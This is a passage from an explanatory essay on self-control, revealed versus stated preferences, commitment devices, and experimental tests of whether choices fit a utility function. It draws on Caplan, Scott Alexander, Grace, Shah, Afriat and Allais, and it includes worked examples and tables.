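The effect of hiding food supports the same conclusion. Most people find it easier to ignore nuts in a cupboard than nuts on the table, though fetching them might take only thirty seconds. With k = 1 per day, a delay of thirty seconds reduces a reward's value by about 0.03%. To halve its value in that time, k would have to be 2,880 per day, and someone who discounted that steeply would care almost nothing about tomorrow. So either the sight of the nuts matters or the effort of getting up does. Putting the nuts in a covered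 bowl on the table would test which, because lifting the lid takes hardly any time or effort. If people still ate less than from an open bowl, the sight of the nuts would be the most likely explanation. Gul and Pesendorfer could make their model fit this result by letting v depend on what is visible, but they would then be adopting much of the tendency view.

Some choices made ahead of time fit discounting better. When people choose a film to watch in three months, they tend to pick something serious, such as *Schindler's List*, but when the day comes, they often switch to something lighter. They can do this without a particular film in sight to tempt them. Models of present bias predict the switch because a harrowing film is unpleasant to watch now and rewarding later. Another possible explanation is that people don't know three months ahead how tired they will be, but this should also make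 some of them switch from light films to serious ones, unless people consistently overestimate how much energy they will have. People may also pick a serious film to look cultivated, since they won't have to watch it if they can change their minds later.

These explanations are compatible. The tendency view better explains why a covered bowl helps, while discounting better explains why people agree in March to things they regret in June. Neither deals with every decision, because people can't act against a judgement they haven't formed. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Holton's later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, people often decide without judging that any option is best, because they are indifferent, can't compare the options or don't have time.

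### Tying one's own hands

A *commitment device* is something a person uses now to restrict or penalise his own later choices. A smoker might hand over money that he will lose if he smokes. An airline passenger who doesn't want to eat the brownie on his tray can smear mayonnaise on it. Under standard economic theory, he has no reason to do this, because he could leave the brownie uneaten, and spoiling it only removes an option.

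Demand for such devices is therefore a way to test the accounts, which make different predictions about it. An exponential discounter with no other reason to restrict herself would never pay for one. A present-biased person would pay only if she expected to give in without it. If she naively believed that she would stick to her plan, she would refuse the device and then fail. Gul and Pesendorfer's dieter would pay even if he expected to succeed without it. A creature with only tendencies would have no use for a device, because it would have no aim to protect from its later behaviour. The passenger who spoils the brownie, like the person who shuts the kitchen door, has at least one preference, as well as a tendency strong enough that he takes precautions against it.

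The economist Richard Thaler has described a dinner party at which he and his fellow graduate students ate half a bowl of cashews before the meal. He removed the bowl, and everyone thanked him. The guests could have stopped eating at any time, so by the standard theory, losing the option to continue could not have made them better off. Their thanks would make sense if they expected to go on eating, or if they were tired of resisting. But the thanks are weak evidence for either explanation, because guests also thank their hosts out of politeness and nobody had to pay to have the nuts removed.

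Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi later used the same idea in a savings plan called Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agree in advance to save more each time they get a raise. Their 2004 paper reported that the plan greatly increased saving. Present bias can explain why people accept, since the sacrifice comes later. But the plan is weak evidence that they want to restrict their future choices. Employees can leave it, so it may work mainly because staying in requires no action. Their take-home pay also never falls, which may matter to people who dislike losing money more than they like gaining it.

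People may accept a real penalty for, say, skipping the gym because they misunderstand the offer, want to please the researcher or sign without much thought. Economists can check for this by offering the same people a second contract that penalises the opposite behaviour, such as going to the gym too often. Someone who accepts both contracts can't be using them to pursue a single goal. If many people accept both, the number who accept the first overstates how many want help with self-control.

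Low demand for such contracts is equally hard to interpret. A smoker may expect to relapse and still refuse to stake money on quitting because she wants to keep the option of smoking on a terrible day. Others don't need a contract because they have already arranged their lives to avoid temptation. The encyclopedia cites evidence that planning ahead and changing one's surroundings may work better than resisting temptation in the moment, and that people with a reputation for self-control may rarely have to resist at all. A man who never buys cookies will seldom break a resolution not to eat them, but a researcher who counted only the times he struggled with temptation would miss most of his self-control.

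## When words and deeds disagree, which shows what a person wants?

A man says he wants to stop drinking, but he drinks most evenings. Stopping is his *stated goal*, meaning what he says he wants, sincerely or not. His *revealed preference*, what an observer would infer from his choices, is to drink. If he has a single ranking of outcomes, his words and deeds can't both show it correctly, and economists have usually trusted the deeds. On the tendency view, he may really want to stop and also have a strong tendency to drink.

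### How often people do what they intend

Psychologists measure the gap between words and deeds by asking people what they intend to do and later checking what they did. Conner and Norman (2025) combine six reviews in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* and find an average correlation of 0.42 between intention and behaviour across 465 studies. McDermott (2016) reports that an earlier review by Paschal Sheeran found a higher average of 0.53.

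Suppose half the people in a group intend to exercise, and half the group ends up exercising. A correlation of 0.42 between intention and behaviour would mean that 71% of those who intended to exercise did so, compared with 29% of those who didn't intend to. Conner and Norman still find a correlation of 0.22 after allowing for past behaviour, so asking people what they intend helps predict what they will do even when their habits are already known.

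These correlations don't show how much behaviour would change if intentions changed. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) collected 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. The average treated person was therefore ahead of about 75% of the untreated group in intention, but only about 64% in behaviour.

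Some of that change probably didn't come from intentions. Conner and Norman report that in 15 other experiments from the same review, the treatment barely affected intentions (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20. Compared with these, the 47 experiments produced 0.59 more change in intention but only 0.16 more change in behaviour. This comparison is rough because the treatments differed. Webb and Sheeran also selected experiments in which intentions had clearly risen. In some of these, chance would have exaggerated the rise and made the shortfall in behaviour look bigger than it was.

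In a later review of 25 experiments on diet and exercise, intentions rose by 0.64 and behaviour by 0.41. In another, of 11 experiments on exercise alone, intentions rose by 0.45 and behaviour by 0.15. Treatments that made exercise seem more enjoyable, or otherwise improved people's feelings about it, changed those feelings by 0.43, and exercise rose by 0.38 in the 14 studies that also measured it. These were different experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the much larger increase in exercise fits the idea that people respond more to how an activity feels than to what they have resolved to do.

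The gap between intention and behaviour includes people who changed their minds and people who couldn't do what they planned, so it doesn't measure how often people act against a goal they still hold. In one study by Conner and Godin, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable and 0.27 among those whose intentions shifted. Intentions also predict health behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances, possibly because the same goal is harder to reach with less time and money. If someone plans to swim every week and then loses the bus service she needs to get to the pool, her failure to go doesn't show that she never wanted to swim.

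### The case for deeds

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behaviour that didn't rely on asking people what they wanted. He hoped to free the subject "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Isaac's lecture notes). If a shopper buys apples when she could have afforded pears, she reveals a preference for apples. The theory requires that she not buy the pears on another day when she could afford the apples. By 1947, Samuelson accepted that choice-based and preference-based approaches could complement each other.

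The economist Bryan Caplan applies this way of thinking to addiction in *The Economics of Szasz* (2006), which builds on the work of Thomas Szasz, the psychiatrist who called mental illness a myth. In consumer theory, someone doesn't do something either because a constraint prevents her or because she prefers something else. A paralysed woman can't walk, however much she wants to. Caplan argues that an alcoholic, by contrast, has "an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other goods". In a post on Econlib (2018), he guesses that perhaps 95% of alcoholics simply value drink more than they value their families.

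Caplan proposes the "Gun-to-the-Head Test" to distinguish constraints from preferences. If an alcoholic would stop drinking at gunpoint, he was able to stop all along and preferred not to. Milder incentives also work as a test. Caplan cites studies in which people bought fewer hard drugs when the price rose, and others in which many heavy users of alcohol and drugs gave them up for a moderate payment.

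Caplan suspects that alcoholics express regret because it protects them from blame and punishment. They needn't be consciously lying. In a later reply, *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, he compares "I can't stop drinking" to "I can't come to your party", which people routinely say when they mean they don't want to come.

The studies of incentives are good evidence against the claim that addicts have no control over what they do. But they don't show what the drinker wants when nobody is paying or threatening him.

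### What the gun shows

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who devised the blue-minimizing robot, has argued with Caplan about this for years. In *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, Alexander (2020) points out that many physical illnesses fail the gun test too. He once had shingles, which made him itch so badly that he couldn't help scratching in public. If someone had threatened to shoot him for scratching, he would have stopped. By Caplan's test, shingles had merely given him a preference for scratching. Someone with a migraine would also leave her dark room for a noisy party to avoid being shot.

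Caplan replies that a physical illness usually reduces what a person can do as well as what he wants to do. Someone with flu, for instance, can lift less weight. Alexander finds this irrelevant, because people dislike flu for making them feel too ill to work or do anything else, not because they can lift less. He adds that most people with flu could go to work at gunpoint.

Alexander offers a different model, based loosely on research into how lampreys choose between actions. Different parts of the brain propose plans, each plan has a certain strength, and the strongest one wins. He illustrates it with an imaginary drinker who wants to look after his family:

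| What has changed | Strength of staying sober | Strength of drinking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 200 |
| He takes naltrexone, a drug that reduces the urge to drink, and makes sober friends at Alcoholics Anonymous | 120 | 180 |
| A therapist helps him picture his family vividly, and his boss threatens to fire him | 150 | 180 |
| He stakes $20,000 on staying sober and reads a book about self-control | 190 | 180 |
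| A friend dies and he stops going to meetings | 170 | 200 |

He stays sober only in the fourth row. A threat at gunpoint would add thousands of points to the sober side, so he would stop drinking at once in any row. This would show he values his life more than drink, but not that he is content to drink when his life isn't immediately at risk.

Alexander doesn't claim that the model is literally true of humans, and the evidence that the brain weighs everything on one scale is limited. But Caplan could accept the whole table, since a plan that wins because it is stronger looks very much like what an economist calls a preference. He and Alexander would then predict the same behaviour but still disagree about whether the winning plan is what the man wants, and more observations of his drinking wouldn't settle that.

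The line between preferences and constraints is also hard to draw. In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander imagines that he usually stops running after 5 km. A demon threatens to kill him unless he continues, then makes worse threats and promises him a million dollars, and he collapses after 7.1 km. By Caplan's test, he preferred not to run 7.1 km but was unable to run 7.2 km, although the same exhaustion made both difficult. Caplan had already conceded that some cases are unclear, but he thinks there are few of them and that a person who does something either wanted to or had to.

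The gun test also can't distinguish a preference from a tendency, because threats can suppress either. A better test is whether the drinker keeps seeking alcohol when it isn't in front of him. A man who hides bottles around the house, and drives across town when the nearest shop is shut, has more than a tendency to drink. Caplan is right that such a man has a preference for drink, even if the man would be glad to lose it.

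### What a choice leaves out

Inferring people's preferences from their choices requires knowing what they believed. A traveller who boards the wrong train by mistake hasn't revealed a preference for its destination. John Beshears and colleagues (2008) discuss other cases where choices can mislead, such as when people accept a default, face complicated options or have little experience of what they are choosing. If most employees stay in whatever pension plan their employer picks, their choices reveal little about how they want to invest.

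People may also choose out of duty. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen distinguishes *sympathy* from *commitment*. Suppose a woman gives money to a hungry stranger. She acts from sympathy if his hunger upsets her and helping him makes her feel better. She acts from commitment if she gives because she thinks it is right, even though she expects to be no happier and would rather have kept the money. *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) lists narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment as the three motives on which Sen's critique of rational choice theory depends.

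Someone who would hate to look after a sick relative may do it because she promised to. An economist can say that her utility function includes doing the right thing. That may describe her choices well, but then the economist can't conclude that she is better off with whatever she chooses, because her choices may follow a consistent ranking that has little to do with her own welfare.

Sen also argued that a single ranking of options is too simple to describe such a person. She may also have *metarankings*, which are rankings of the preferences she could have. The drinker, for example, may prefer drinking to staying sober but would rather have the opposite preference. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a related point in 1971 with the example of an unwilling addict, who wants his drug but also wants not to act on that desire. If he takes the drug, an observer can see which desire he acted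 on, but not which one he wanted to act on.

### The case for words

According to Alexander, Caplan accepts that most depressed people don't want to be depressed, and says they have a *meta-preference*, a preference about their preferences. Alexander thinks that calling both levels "preferences" hides the difference that matters. He calls a preference a *goal* if the person would want to have it, and an *urge* if the person would rather be without it.

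To show why the difference matters, he imagines a machine that remotely gives Caplan an urge to slap himself. Caplan could in theory resist it, but in practice he never does, and he loses his job and his friends. He doesn't enjoy the slapping or think it reasonable. Anyone who looked only at his behaviour would infer a strong preference for slapping himself, but it would be reasonable for Caplan to find and destroy the machine, and for other people to help him.

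In an earlier LessWrong post, Anna Salamon drew a similar distinction between urges, such as the pull of a cup of hot cocoa, and goals, which she defined as things people tell themselves they are aiming at. Her definition requires less than Alexander's. A man might tell himself every January that he is aiming to learn Italian, and not mind that he never does. He has a goal in Salamon's sense, but his words alone are poor evidence that he wants to speak Italian.

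What people say they want is more convincing when they make sacrifices for it. In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, Alexander (2015) describes an alcoholic who attends Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years, gets drunk after one very bad day, and then goes back to his meetings. He attended well over 400 meetings and got drunk once, which is hard to explain if he preferred to drink and went only to look respectable. Alexander also says that about 95% of psychiatric outpatients and about half of psychiatric inpatients are there by choice.

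Going to a meeting is also a deed, so this man's actions conflict with one another. An observer who counted only the binge would infer that he prefers drink, but one who also counted the meetings would have to explain why he spent so many evenings trying to avoid it. The patients who took semaglutide to drink less and the dieter who shuts the kitchen door also show something of what they want by what they do. Caplan's argument is more convincing for a heavy drinker who never tries to stop and tells everyone to leave him alone, which is the kind of person Caplan says he has in mind.

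Alexander doubts that even this man is doing what he wants in every sense. Some people refuse treatment because they expect to lose the alcohol and get nothing in return. If they drink to forget a trauma, they might gladly accept something else that worked as well and did less harm. Their drinking would then show that they prefer it to being sober and miserable, the only alternative they thought they had.

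Caplan asks whether Alexander would react differently if a patient said, "I've gotten tired of my self-destructive preferences, please help me." This is a fair question about whether to call addiction a disease, because wishing for a different preference doesn't make the present one an illness. But in asking it, Caplan grants that the patient has a goal his drinking alone wouldn't reveal. Caplan also argues that if people were divided against themselves, a tech giant would have grown out of stickK.com, a website where they can stake money on keeping their resolutions. But low demand for such commitment devices is weak evidence either way.

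### Reasons to doubt words

People are often wrong about why they act as they do. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people who explain their own behaviour may be giving a plausible theory rather than reporting what caused it. In experiments on *choice blindness*, researchers secretly swap the option a person chose for the one they rejected, and many people don't notice and then explain why they chose the option they had rejected.

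These findings cast more doubt on people's explanations of their behavior than on their reports of what they want. A drinker can be wrong about why he drinks and still be right that he wants to stop. Choice blindness raises more doubt about preferences themselves, but it may be easier to produce when people hardly care which option they get than when the choice matters to them, as it would if their job were at stake.

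The economist Robin Hanson argues that people often state noble motives to impress others while pursuing less noble ones, perhaps without realising it. This would explain why stated goals are so often admirable. It could also explain why someone who says that helping others matters most to him gives away very little, although he may instead forget to give, or be swayed by his own comforts because they are always in front of him, unlike the people he could help.

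Social pressure can also affect which desires people endorse. A gay teenager in a strictly religious community may sincerely wish to be straight, and Caplan bets that most gay teenagers would take a pill that made them so. Their attraction would count as an urge under Alexander's definition, and he admits that this is awkward. The ordinary hunger of a woman of normal weight who wants to be as thin as a supermodel would also count as an urge. In both cases, what the person endorses may depend more on other people's standards than on what would make their life go well. Emily left her chemistry doctorate on impulse, and her feelings may also have been a better guide than her considered judgement.

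### Bargaining with the unconscious

Hanson and Alexander disagreed about what to do when a conscious goal conflicts with an unconscious one. Alexander had written that conscious minds can be rational and moral and unconscious minds can't, so nobody needs to care what unconscious minds think. Hanson objected that this was biased towards the conscious side, and said the fair solution was a compromise.

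Alexander replied that it makes sense to negotiate only with something that can keep a bargain. A tornado would go wherever the weather took it, even if a town offered it some empty villages to destroy in exchange for leaving the real ones alone. In his view, the unconscious likewise seeks rewards and avoids punishments, whatever a person thinks it has agreed to. A person can still give in to some urges for practical reasons, just as foresters allow small fires to burn so that fuel doesn't build up for a big one.

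Someone who allows himself cake on Sundays might therefore be following either man's advice. The difference would show if a harmless pill could remove his wish for cake. Alexander would have no reason to refuse the pill just to protect the urge. But if unconscious aims deserve a fair share, the pill would leave the unconscious aim with nothing, and anyone taking it would need a reason.

Alexander's reply works well for an urge that depends on a cue, like the dieter's pull towards a cookie, but less well for unconscious aims that people pursue flexibly. If a man says he cares only about truth but keeps changing his opinions, friends and hobbies in ways that raise his status, his pursuit of status looks much more like a preference than a tornado's path does. A persistent aim can still be a bad one, so this doesn't settle whether status deserves a share of his life.

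A commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* agreed with Alexander for a different reason. He thought it a mistake to call someone irrational because his stated preferences differ from his revealed ones. If a person decides he doesn't want to do something, the fact that he seems to be trying to do it is no reason to do it. Another commenter pointed out that people's philosophical opinions vary much more than their basic desires, so if their real values come from reflection, those values will vary a great deal too. Some people will also decide, on reflection, that their basic desires should count for a lot.

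### Wanting social media and using it

Someone who spends two hours a day on social media and says it is a waste of time may be using it against her own wishes, or she may be saying what sounds respectable. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid people to use social media less for a limited period. Use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that the habit had weakened. Letting people set limits on their own future use also reduced it, which suggests poor self-control.

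Suppose a woman's use falls from 120 minutes a day to 80 while she is paid to cut back, then rises only to 100 when the payments stop. Half the reduction has lasted, so her original use must have been partly a result of past use. She may still have wanted it, just as a pianist who practises every day may come to play more and be glad of it.

Limits are better evidence about what she wants. If she sets a limit of 90 minutes for tomorrow and would otherwise use the app for 120, she chooses half an hour less in advance than she would at the time. Someone who was happy with 120 minutes both times would have no reason to set the limit, except perhaps to please the researchers. But the limit doesn't prove that her choice in advance is the right one, because she may have forgotten how dull tomorrow's train journey will be.

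Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues investigated a different possibility and found users who would pay for everyone to leave a platform, themselves included. Suppose a student would want $50 to leave while her friends stayed, but would pay $20 for all of them to leave together. If a world without the platform is worth 0 to her, her answers imply the following values:

| Situation | Value to her |
|---|---|
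| Nobody uses the platform | 0 |
| Everyone uses it, including her | −$20 |
| Everyone uses it except her | −$70 |

She uses the platform every day because being left out would be $50 worse. She has never had the option of abolishing it, so her daily use doesn't show that she is glad it exists. Her words ("I wish this didn't exist") and her deeds fit a single ranking, with no platform first, using it second, and being left out last. She doesn't need more self-control. A limit on her own use would leave her worse off, while an agreement among her friends to quit would help.

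A complaint about social media can therefore reflect poor self-control, a trap that people create for one another, or just a wish to look serious. Asking users whether they regret their use wouldn't distinguish the first two, because both kinds of user would say yes.

### Tests that disagree

Researchers and philosophers use several tests to decide whether a desire is one that a person really wants to act on.

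| Test | Evidence that the person wants it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stability across situations | She pursues it by other means when the usual one fails | A harmful craving can also be persistent |
| Choice in advance | She chooses it for a later date | She may misjudge how she will feel, or choose what looks good |
| Regret | She isn't sorry afterwards | People regret reasonable gambles that they lose, and may claim regret to avoid blame |
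| Informed endorsement | She still approves of the desire when she understands its causes and effects | Her approval may depend on what others will accept |

Alexander's imaginary button that would remove a desire is a version of the last test. It can disagree with the test of stability, as with Prader-Willi syndrome, a genetic condition that causes constant, extreme hunger. Alexander quotes a newspaper report that children with the syndrome have memorised credit-card numbers to order food in secret and drilled the door off a locked refrigerator. One teenager died after overeating at a family party. Few desires are more stable or make people more resourceful. But a patient who knew that eating could kill him might well want to be rid of the hunger, and most people would think it right to help him by locking up the food.

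Another of Alexander's examples is a religious man in the 1950s who is attracted to men and wishes he weren't. His attraction is stable but he doesn't endorse it, so the two tests disagree in the same way. Here, though, many people today would say that his attraction is a better guide to how he should live than his wish to be rid of it. Always trusting endorsement, or always trusting stability, gives an answer that seems wrong in one of these two cases.

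One difference is that Prader-Willi hunger would be dangerous even if everybody approved of it. Much of the religious man's distress comes from other people's disapproval and from beliefs he might give up, and without them he might be happy to be attracted to men. It therefore helps to ask whether a person would still reject the desire without the social pressure. Nobody can observe the answer directly, but the man might learn part of it by moving to a city where he could live openly. If he still wished to be straight after years there, because his faith mattered more to him than anything else, the two tests would still disagree, and choosing between them would require a judgement about what makes a life go well.

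## Do people's choices fit a utility function when they are tested?

A man who drinks most evenings and also goes to meetings to help him stop seems to want two incompatible things, but someone could invent a ranking of outcomes that fits both behaviors. Economists use a stricter test, in which they record many of a person's choices and check whether a single utility function could account for all of them. The test is informative only if some patterns of choice would fail it, which depends on what counts as an outcome.

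### A utility function for twitching

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains the argument with a creature that only twitches on the ground. Let h be the whole history of the world up to some moment, and a an action the creature could take next. Its utility function could be

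U(h, a) = 1 if the creature in fact does a after h, and 0 if it doesn't

Every twitch is then the best possible action. The same trick works for the dieter who eats a cookie on the table but not one in the cupboard, and for the woman who pays to trade in a circle, because she may simply like the trades. A traveller who buys flights to Paris and back also ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't cheated her.

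Shah objected to the claim that a highly intelligent AI must pursue goals because it must maximise a utility function. The same objection applies to people. We learn nothing about a person by saying that she maximises a utility function unless we limit what the function can depend on.

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be consistent in principle, but replies that a creature's consistency also depends on the preferences it actually has. For example, two couples might each be sitting in a parked car. One couple are happy to sit there. The other couple can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, so they don't drive off. Neither car moves, but only the second contains a conflict, and that car will probably move once the couple agree.

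In another of Grace's examples, an automated assistant buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for roughly what it had for $5, which is a loss if it cares about gym access and money. An observer could instead suppose that the assistant liked this sequence of deals.

This reply works only for creatures that have preferences as well as behaviour. Grace grants that coherence arguments may not apply to a creature that only tends to behave in certain ways and has nothing like preferences. Observers also can't see preferences directly.

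But an observer can change the circumstances. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an earlier post, Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks up each position in a giant table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The first program adapts, while the second keeps making its old moves and loses to almost anyone. An observer who assumes that the first program is trying to win can predict what it will do under the new rules. The utility function for twitching can't be used to predict anything, because nobody can write it down until the creature has twitched.

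### Two baskets of fruit

To avoid the triviality problem, a researcher has to decide in advance which outcomes count as the same. Economists usually treat identical baskets of goods as the same outcome, regardless of when the shopper buys them or what she bought before. They also assume that she prefers more to less, because otherwise a function that gave every basket the same number would fit any choices.

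Suppose a shopper has £12 to spend on fruit in each of two weeks.

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | What she buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 5 pears | £9 |
| 2 | £2 | £1 | 5 apples, 2 pears | £9 |

In week 1 she could have bought 5 apples and 2 pears for £9 and spent the remaining £3 on more fruit. She chose 2 apples and 5 pears instead, so this basket must have the higher utility. By the same reasoning, her choice in week 2 means the other basket must have the higher utility, and no utility function can satisfy both conditions.

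One basket is *revealed preferred* to another if the shopper chose it when the other cost no more, or if a chain of such choices connects them. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, requires that if basket X is revealed preferred to basket Y, she never chooses Y when X costs less. The chains matter because choices among three or more baskets can form a cycle even if no two of the choices contradict each other directly.

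The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when the choices all fit some continuous utility function that increases with the amount of every good. Usually many such functions fit the same choices.

Few people satisfy GARP perfectly over dozens of choices, so Afriat also proposed an *efficiency index* to measure how close they come. To calculate it, researchers count a basket as turned down only if the shopper could have bought it with a given fraction of her budget. The index is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear, and 1 means full consistency. If the shopper's £12 shrinks to £9, she can only just afford the other basket, so she could be indifferent between the two. Her index is 9/12 = 0.75.

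The *money pump index* measures how much a trader could make from her inconsistency. He could buy each basket for £9 in the week when she didn't choose it, and sell it to her for the £12 she paid in the other week. He would make £6, or 25% of the £24 she spends.

The two measures can disagree, because the efficiency index depends only on the smallest budget cut that would remove the contradiction. Suppose the basket she turned down each week would have cost £6 in week 1 and £11.40 in week 2. Cutting her budgets by 5% would remove the contradiction, so her efficiency index would be 0.95. But the trader would make £6 + £0.60 = £6.60, or 27.5% of her spending.

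### Would a random shopper fail?

Someone who bought fruit at random would usually pass the two-week test. In week 1 her possible baskets run from no apples and 6 pears to 12 apples and no pears. Only baskets with four apples or fewer would also be affordable in week 2, so a random choice falls in this range one time in three. The same is true of pears in week 2. She contradicts herself only if both choices fall in the shared range, which happens with probability

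1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9

She would pass eight times out of nine, so passing is very weak evidence that a shopper has a utility function. If prices stayed the same and only her budget changed, she could never fail, because her purchases with the larger budget could not contradict her purchases with the smaller one.

A good test therefore uses many budgets that cross one another. Twenty-two budgets make 231 pairs, so a shopper who chooses at random has many chances to contradict herself. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated random choices on the 22 budgets in their experiment, and only 1.5% of the consistency scores were above 0.9.

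### Dutch savers and American shoppers

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested whose choices fit a utility function best. They had 1,182 Dutch adults each make 25 decisions online about how to divide points between two accounts. The exchange rate between the accounts varied from one decision to the next. At the end, the computer picked one decision and one of its two accounts at random, and each person received the money in that account.

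The average efficiency index was 0.881, meaning budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove the contradictions. High-income people scored 3.3 percentage points higher than low-income people, and young people scored 5.1 points higher than old people. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, even after the researchers controlled for income and education. Consistency may help people build wealth, but managing wealth may also give them practice at such decisions.

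The average score depends heavily on what counts as the same outcome. Someone who put every point in the first account would score a perfect 1, because her choices would maximise the points in that account. But the accounts were equally likely to pay out, so whenever the second account was cheaper, she could have had the same chance of winning more points. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the accounts and their prices swapped. A person who cares only about how much she might win and how likely she is to win it should be just as consistent on the combined set. The average fell to 0.733. Doubling the number of choices may explain part of the fall, because it gives ordinary mistakes more chances to produce a contradiction.

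Harbaugh, Krause and Berry gave a similar test to children in 2001, using snacks and drinks instead of money. Seven-year-olds contradicted themselves more often than older children, but less often than if they had chosen at random. Eleven-year-olds did about as well as university students.

Outside the laboratory, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, found that 396 of 494 American households violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) at least once in their food purchases over two years. Most of the violations were small, with a typical money pump index of about 6%, or $12.80 of an average monthly food bill of $213.

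They couldn't reject the hypothesis that the households were fully consistent and that errors in the recorded prices caused the violations. This is weaker support for consistency than it sounds because, as they acknowledge, their test tends to reject too rarely and assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a household each time it shops.

A high score also doesn't show that a person is weighing outcomes. Someone who always divides her budget so that both accounts pay the same amount will satisfy GARP without comparing any other options. Choi and colleagues point out that people may use simple rules like this to cope with a complex problem, in which case the ranking inferred from their choices may not be their true one. In a second experiment by Chen and colleagues, about a quarter of the 302 participants chose options near the middle when the two prices were similar. Those who did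 this with gambles were more than twice as likely as others to do it when dividing money with a stranger (45% compared with 20%). This looks more like a tendency to pick the middle than a considered view about both risk and generosity.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

All the decisions in an experiment like the Dutch one have the same form. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's rankings could reverse when the form of the decision changed.

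Suppose one bet gives a 90% chance of winning £10 and another gives a 10% chance of winning £90, so both are worth £9 on average. Many people choose the safer bet when offered a choice between bets like these. But when asked the lowest price they would accept for each bet, the same people often ask more for the riskier one. For example, a woman might choose the safer bet but ask £8 for it and £15 for the other, so her choice and her prices rank the bets in opposite orders. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that poor experimental methods caused these reversals, but in 1979 they found that the reversals persisted when people played for real money.

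Her preferences might form a cycle, in which she prefers the safer bet to the riskier one, the riskier one to £12, and £12 to the safer one. Or she might have set too high a price for the riskier bet, perhaps because being asked about money made her focus on the £90. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by offering her a choice between the riskier bet and £12. If she takes the £12, she has overpriced the bet. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman used this kind of comparison in 1990 and concluded that overpricing caused most reversals.

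If so, people's choices between bets may be transitive after all. But an economist trying to learn how much this woman valued the riskier bet would get one answer from her choices and another from the prices she gave.

### Allais's lotteries

The choices that Maurice Allais devised test the independence axiom, which expected utility requires and GARP does not.

| Option | Chance of £5 million | Chance of £1 million | Chance of nothing |
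|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people prefer A to B but prefer D to C. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0. Preferring A to B then means

u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.89u(1m)

and subtracting 0.89u(1m) from both sides gives

0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m)

But preferring D to C means that 0.10u(5m) is greater than 0.11u(1m). The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which pays £1 million in A and B and nothing in C and D. Under independence, that shouldn't affect which option a person prefers.

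A defender of expected utility could reply that winning nothing feels worse after turning down a certain million. If winning nothing in that case counts as a separate outcome, with a utility well below 0, choosing A and D is consistent. People do feel regret, so this may be a fair description of what some of them care about. But if a defender can invent a new outcome whenever a choice doesn't fit, the theory becomes as empty as the utility function for twitching. The regret explanation should therefore make other predictions too, for example that people who feel little regret about other decisions will choose B more often.

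Chen and colleagues, citing recent research, mention that some of the apparent violations may also be mistakes. Suppose everyone really prefers A and C, but the second choice is harder because its options seem more alike. If 10% of people choose wrongly the first time and 40% the second, then 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% will choose A and D, and only 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% will choose B and C. The difference would look like a systematic violation of independence, though it came entirely from mistakes. But mistakes of this kind couldn't make most people choose D. The best evidence against expected utility is therefore a majority for A in the first choice and a majority for D in the second.

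A person who deliberately chooses A and D may still have a complete and transitive ranking of all lotteries. Some utility function could represent that ranking, but it wouldn't take von Neumann and Morgenstern's form.

### Two descriptions of one outbreak

People also choose differently when only the wording changes, which regret can't explain. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nothing was done. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Most preferred to save the 200. Another group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Most of this group preferred the gamble.

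If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so both groups had the same two options. A utility function could fit both majorities' choices only if it assigned different values to 200 people surviving and 400 dying, and hardly anyone who noticed that these are the same outcome would defend that.

A more promising defence is that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", because the phrase doesn't say what happens to the other 400. Researchers can test this by stating what happens to all 600 people in both versions. If the difference disappeared, people would have been responding sensibly to what they thought the words meant.

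Different people answered each version, so the experiment can't show which individuals were inconsistent. But chance alone is unlikely to explain a large difference between randomly assigned groups, so many people must have been disposed to answer differently depending on whether they read about survivors or deaths.

### Do preferences really go round in circles?

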